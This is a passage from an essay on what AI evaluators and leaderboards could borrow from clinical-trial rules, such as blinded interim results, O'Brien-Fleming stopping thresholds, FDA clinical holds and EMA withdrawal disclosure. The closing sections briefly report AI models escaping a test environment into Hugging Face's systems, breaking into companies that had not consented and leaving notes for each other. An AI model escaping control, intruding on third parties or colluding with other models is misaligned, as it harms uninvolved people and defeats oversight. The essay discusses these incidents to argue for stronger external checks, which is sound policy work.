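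A limit on entries is the worst of the four options for a developer trying to improve its model. In the example with differing variants, cutting the number from 27 to three removes about 5 points of error but loses 21 points of real improvement, and three tries can still noticeably exaggerate the score. The better argument for a limit is that private variants take up battles that public models could have had, and large companies have far more variants to enter.

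Using only fresh votes for the final score corrects the error and lets developers test as much as they like. The final score would be delayed by perhaps 1,200 to 3,000 votes, and until then the leaderboard could show no score or a clearly marked provisional one. Developers would lose some publicity on launch day, when a high ranking is most valuable to them. Arena already has most of this rule, but it would need to discard the pre-release votes. It would also need to publish the number of variants and their scores to show how extensively a developer had searched for the highest-scoring one.

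## How medicine stops trials and handles withdrawn applications

Medicine has the most developed rules of any field for stopping a test partway. Since the early 1960s, some drug trials have had outside committees that judge whether early results are good or bad enough to end the trial. Statisticians have also worked out how people who check results early can mistake luck for a real effect. A researcher who keeps checking a trial and stops when the results look good benefits from luck, as does a developer that publishes the best of 27 Arena scores.

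In a typical large trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get the new drug or to join a control group, which gets a placebo or the usual treatment. If the trial is blinded, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting what. The sponsor, usually a drug company, takes responsibility for the trial.

### A committee that knows more than the company

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts, independent of the sponsor, that reviews a trial's results while the trial is running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains how these committees should work. A committee may recommend that the sponsor continue the trial, change it, suspend it until someone resolves an uncertainty, or end it. Its written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient joins, sets out when it will meet, what data it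 will see and what it may recommend.

A statistician independent of the sponsor compares the treatment groups for the committee in a closed session. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and late data but does not see the comparison.

The sponsor does not see the results during the trial because knowing them could change how it runs the trial. A company that learned its drug was slightly behind might switch to a measure of success on which the drug was ahead. Not knowing the results also lets the sponsor respond to outside information, such as a new side effect found in another company's trial, without anyone suspecting that it is reacting to its own results.

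After most meetings, the committee tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed. When it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed for the decision. It may recommend lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk, or warning participants about a new danger.

A data monitoring committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. But the sponsor can't quietly ignore a safety recommendation, because it has to investigate whether it must report the finding to the FDA. US rules require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm, in guidance it still listed as a draft in July 2026.

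The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone replacement therapy, shows how such a committee works. Its organisers thought the treatment might cause breast cancer and planned in advance how to watch for it. In 2002, cases among women taking oestrogen with progestin crossed the limit the organisers had set, and they stopped their trial of that combination after about five years of a planned eight and a half.

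### Five looks at the same data

Researchers usually judge a result by its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. A drug with no effect therefore has a 5% chance of passing a single test.

If a committee applies the 5% test at five equally spaced points and stops at the first pass, a worthless drug has about a 14% chance of passing. The chance is less than five times 5% because each look includes the data from earlier ones. With ten looks, it rises to about 19%.

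Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979, which is to demand overwhelming evidence early and almost ordinary evidence at the end. Let Z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive risk of 5%, the committee stops at look k if

|Z| ≥ 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of data | Z needed to stop | p-value needed | False-positive risk used so far | Smallest measured effect that stops the trial (true effect = 1) |
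|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 0.13% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 0.9% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 5% | 0.6 |

The early looks make the final test only slightly stricter for the sponsor. The final threshold is 0.041 instead of 0.05, so a p-value of 0.045 would narrowly fail. Stuart Pocock's earlier method uses the same threshold, about 0.016, at all five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but much harder to pass the final test.

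O'Brien and Fleming's method fixes the number and spacing of the interim looks at the data, which is inconvenient when patients join more slowly than expected or a committee wants an extra meeting. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced alpha spending, named after the Greek letter that statisticians use for the false-positive risk. Researchers choose in advance a curve that sets how much of the 5% risk they may have used by each stage of the trial. A common curve, which approximates O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds, allows 0.3% by the halfway point and 1.5% by the time 70% of the data are in.

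Suppose the committee first meets at the halfway point and stops the trial if the p-value is below 0.003. If it then adds a meeting at 70%, the statistician sets a threshold that uses the next 1.2 percentage points of the allowed false-positive rate. The committee can change its timetable, but not because the results look promising, since the calculation assumes that the timing doesn't depend on the results.

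Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They may also stop for futility, when a trial is very unlikely to succeed. Stopping for futility can't produce a false claim that the drug works, but it can end the trial of a useful drug whose early results were poor by chance.

### Why early success looks too good

The thresholds control how often a worthless drug passes, but they do not make the measured benefit accurate when a trial stops early. The last column of the table shows why, assuming that the drug has exactly the effect the researchers planned for and that a single final test would have had a 90% chance of detecting it. At the second look, the trial stops only if the measured effect is at least about 1.6 times the true one. About one such trial in eight will stop there, and the measured benefit will be too high in all of them.

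Dirk Bassler and colleagues tested for this pattern in a 2010 study. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early for benefit. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and a formal stopping rule did not remove it. The study's protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, attributes the bias to rules that tend to stop a trial at a "random high".

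Comparing stopped trials with completed ones probably overstates the problem. Trials that reach their planned end are the ones that had no early lucky streak, so their average effect is slightly too low. But stopping trials when early results look good still makes the stopped trials' average too high, and small trials that stop very early deserve particular suspicion.

There is still a strong ethical case for stopping early. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%, and a trial has 1,000 patients left to enrol, half of them in the control group. If the trial continues, about 50 people in that group will die who would have survived on the drug. Patients outside the trial are also waiting for the drug. But if the trial stops early, doctors may give the drug to a million people based on an exaggerated result, without knowing how long the benefit lasts or what side effects appear in the third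 year. Strict thresholds for stopping early are a reasonable compromise, since they still allow a trial to stop when the evidence is overwhelming.

Sponsors also have a commercial interest in an early success, because the drug reaches the market sooner and with a flattering result. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, therefore asks researchers to state why a trial stopped, who decided, and what part the funder played.

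### Clocks for regulators and companies

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. In September 2026, the FDA began a pilot that lets its staff review parts of an application in advance, but FDA (2026) still refers to the 30-day period. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the pilot leaves the agency's authority unchanged.

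The FDA can delay a proposed trial or suspend a running one by imposing a clinical hold. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. In later-phase trials, a clearly deficient design is also enough. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the matter with the sponsor. It can impose the hold by telephone, but must briefly explain the reason at once and give a written explanation within 30 days. During a hold on a running trial, no new patients may start the drug, and existing patients must stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

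Once the sponsor has addressed every issue in the order and asked for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 calendar days to reply with reasons.

| Event | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA reviews a proposed first trial | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| The FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days | The hold continues |
| The FDA answers a sponsor's complete response | 30 days | The hold continues |
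| A US sponsor ends a trial after concluding that it should stop because of an unreasonable risk | 5 working days | The sponsor has broken the rules |
| An EU sponsor reports a temporary halt | 15 days | The sponsor has broken the rules |
| An EU trial remains halted | 2 years | The trial counts as over |

If the FDA does not respond before a trial starts, the sponsor can go ahead, but after a hold the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees. The stricter rule after a hold is sensible, because by then officials have identified a specific problem, and patients should not bear the risk of a slow reply. The appeal process is weaker, because the sponsor first takes a scientific dispute to the officials who made the decision, and the rules set no deadline for an answer. The sponsor can ask those officials to consult outside experts. The FDA also does not normally disclose a hold on an unapproved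 drug, so the public usually depends on the company to announce it.

A sponsor may withdraw its investigational application at any time without harming a later one. It must then end its trials and recover or dispose of unused supplies. If it withdraws for a safety reason, it must explain the reason to the FDA, every investigator and the ethics boards that approved the research.

In the European Union, the restart rules depend on why the sponsor halted the trial. *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial*, a chapter of the 2014 regulation on clinical trials, gives the sponsor 15 days to report and explain a halt unrelated to the balance of benefit and risk, such as one caused by a supply shortage. The sponsor must also report the restart within 15 days of restarting. If the balance has changed, the sponsor must report the halt without undue delay, and within 15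 days at most. It then needs authorisation to restart, according to *Temporary halt*, a page from CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research.

The two-year limit stops a sponsor from indefinitely describing an abandoned trial as paused. Once the trial counts as over, the sponsor has a year to submit a summary of its results, whatever they are.

### Leaving before a refusal

After testing a drug in trials, a company applies for permission to sell it. In Europe and the United States, the company can withdraw the application before the regulator decides. Citeline's *Jumping Before They Were Pushed* describes two companies, Kiadis Pharma and Aradigm, that withdrew European applications after learning that rejection was likely. This is selective withdrawal, but in Europe the regulator's doubts still become public.

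The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a plain-language explanation of each withdrawal, normally the day after the next meeting of its scientific committee. If the committee has already adopted an assessment, the explanation includes the committee's latest position. EMA's *Procedural advice on publication of information on withdrawals of applications* also commits the agency to publishing the last adopted assessment report within three months of receiving the withdrawal letter, for both new drugs and new uses of existing ones. Sanofi withdrew an application concerning its drug Dupixent on 24 June 2026, and EMA first published its record of the withdrawal on 23 July.

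A company can still withdraw its application early, which leaves outsiders much less to read, because the committee normally adopts its first assessment about 120 days into the review. A company that withdraws later avoids a formal refusal and can return with better data, but everyone can see why it withdrew.

The FDA has traditionally disclosed much less. When it cannot approve a drug as submitted, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. For decades it treated these letters as confidential, according to Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025), and companies chose what to tell investors and patients. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

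In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 old complete response letters. That September, it promised to publish new letters promptly and released 89 more, all about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to publish in real time all Complete Response Letters*, letters about withdrawn or abandoned applications would appear in batches.

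The FDA's policy of publishing its rejection letters has been unstable. The agency's own regulations treat even the existence of an unannounced application as confidential (BioSpace, *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, 2026). In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters and to give companies notice of each publication and ten days to object (BioSpace, *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*, 2026). The FDA paused publication that month, released 14 letters in July, and has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, 2026). By 12 November, it appeared to have paused publication again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*,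 2026).

The petition reasonably objects that competitors can learn from a detailed letter how to get their own drugs approved. Removing trade secrets would meet most of that objection, though it takes staff time. Unlike the European policy, the American one leaves out applications withdrawn before the FDA finishes its review, because the FDA never sends a complete response letter for them. The FDA lists any deficiencies it has found when it acknowledges the withdrawal, but the 2025 policy does not cover those acknowledgements.

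### What AI testers could borrow

Under approval regulation, developers would need a regulator's permission to proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that this approach deserves serious consideration for the most advanced AI models. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a similar case, using the FDA's oversight of medical products as a model. AI testers could adopt several of medicine's rules for stopping trials without adopting the whole approval system.

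The most useful medical practice for AI evaluations is probably hiding interim results from the sponsor. A developer that doesn't know its score cannot withdraw because of it. An outside tester could run a fixed set of secret tasks and give the developer no results until the end, except warnings of urgent danger. This would not work for jailbreak searches, where the developer needs each finding quickly to repair its safeguards. It also would not stop a developer from running similar tests privately and guessing its score, which is much cheaper than running a second drug trial.

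A committee would also help with hazardous tests, as long as others could act before it met. OpenAI's models took only days to get from their test environment into Hugging Face's systems. In its guidance, the FDA recognises that a committee may be too slow for short trials and suggests planned pauses before each dose increase. An AI tester could similarly pause for an independent review before giving a model internet access or more powerful tools, and leave emergency stops to automatic monitors. The European restart rule also suits such tests, because an outsider who had to authorise OpenAI's restart in July might have asked why the models kept trying to escape.

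Medicine's deadlines would need to be shorter for AI. The Commerce Department's halt of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a 30-day limit for giving written reasons would have expired after the model was back. A limit of a few days would better suit a product that millions of people use, with a similar limit for answering the developer's proposed fix. EMA's rule on withdrawals needs less change. AISI could adopt it by publishing its last assessment when a developer withdraws from a test, after removing anything that would help an attacker.

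### Where the comparison fails

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so results from different months can be combined. An AI developer, however, may retrain its model several times during an evaluation. If a tester runs 400 tasks on one version and 600 on the next, the results can't be treated as 1,000 tasks on a single version. The simplest remedy is to freeze the model for the final test and treat any later version as a new model.

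The FDA has a more flexible process for medical devices that contain AI. *Certified Safe* notes that the agency had approved more than 800 of these devices by May 2024. A manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. This works because most such devices have a narrow purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, but a developer of a general-purpose model can rarely predict what its next round of training will change.

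Stopping thresholds also need an endpoint, a single outcome agreed on beforehand, such as death within a year. AI testers have no comparable measure of whether a model is safe. If they watch 20 unrelated measures and react to any result with a p-value below 5%, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If they choose the important measure after seeing the results, O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds no longer limit the risk of a false alarm. The usual calculation also assumes that one patient's outcome does not affect another's, but the models that attacked Hugging Face had been leaving each other notes, so their behaviour was not independent.

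In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue more broadly that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, and many companies may share responsibility for one system. They still think regulators could learn from experiments with other rules and from better tests. Their objections apply more strongly to licensing a model for sale than to rules for stopping a particular test, where the tester can at least specify the model version, the tasks and the permitted targets.

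Participants in a drug trial normally consent to its risks and can leave at any time. The companies that AI models broke into during tests had not consented and had no chance to withdraw. When a committee advises a drug trial's sponsor, the sponsor makes the final decision, but the FDA can impose a hold if the sponsor is wrong. An AI test that could harm strangers needs at least as strong a check, but most developers can overrule their own safety staff without asking anyone outside the company.
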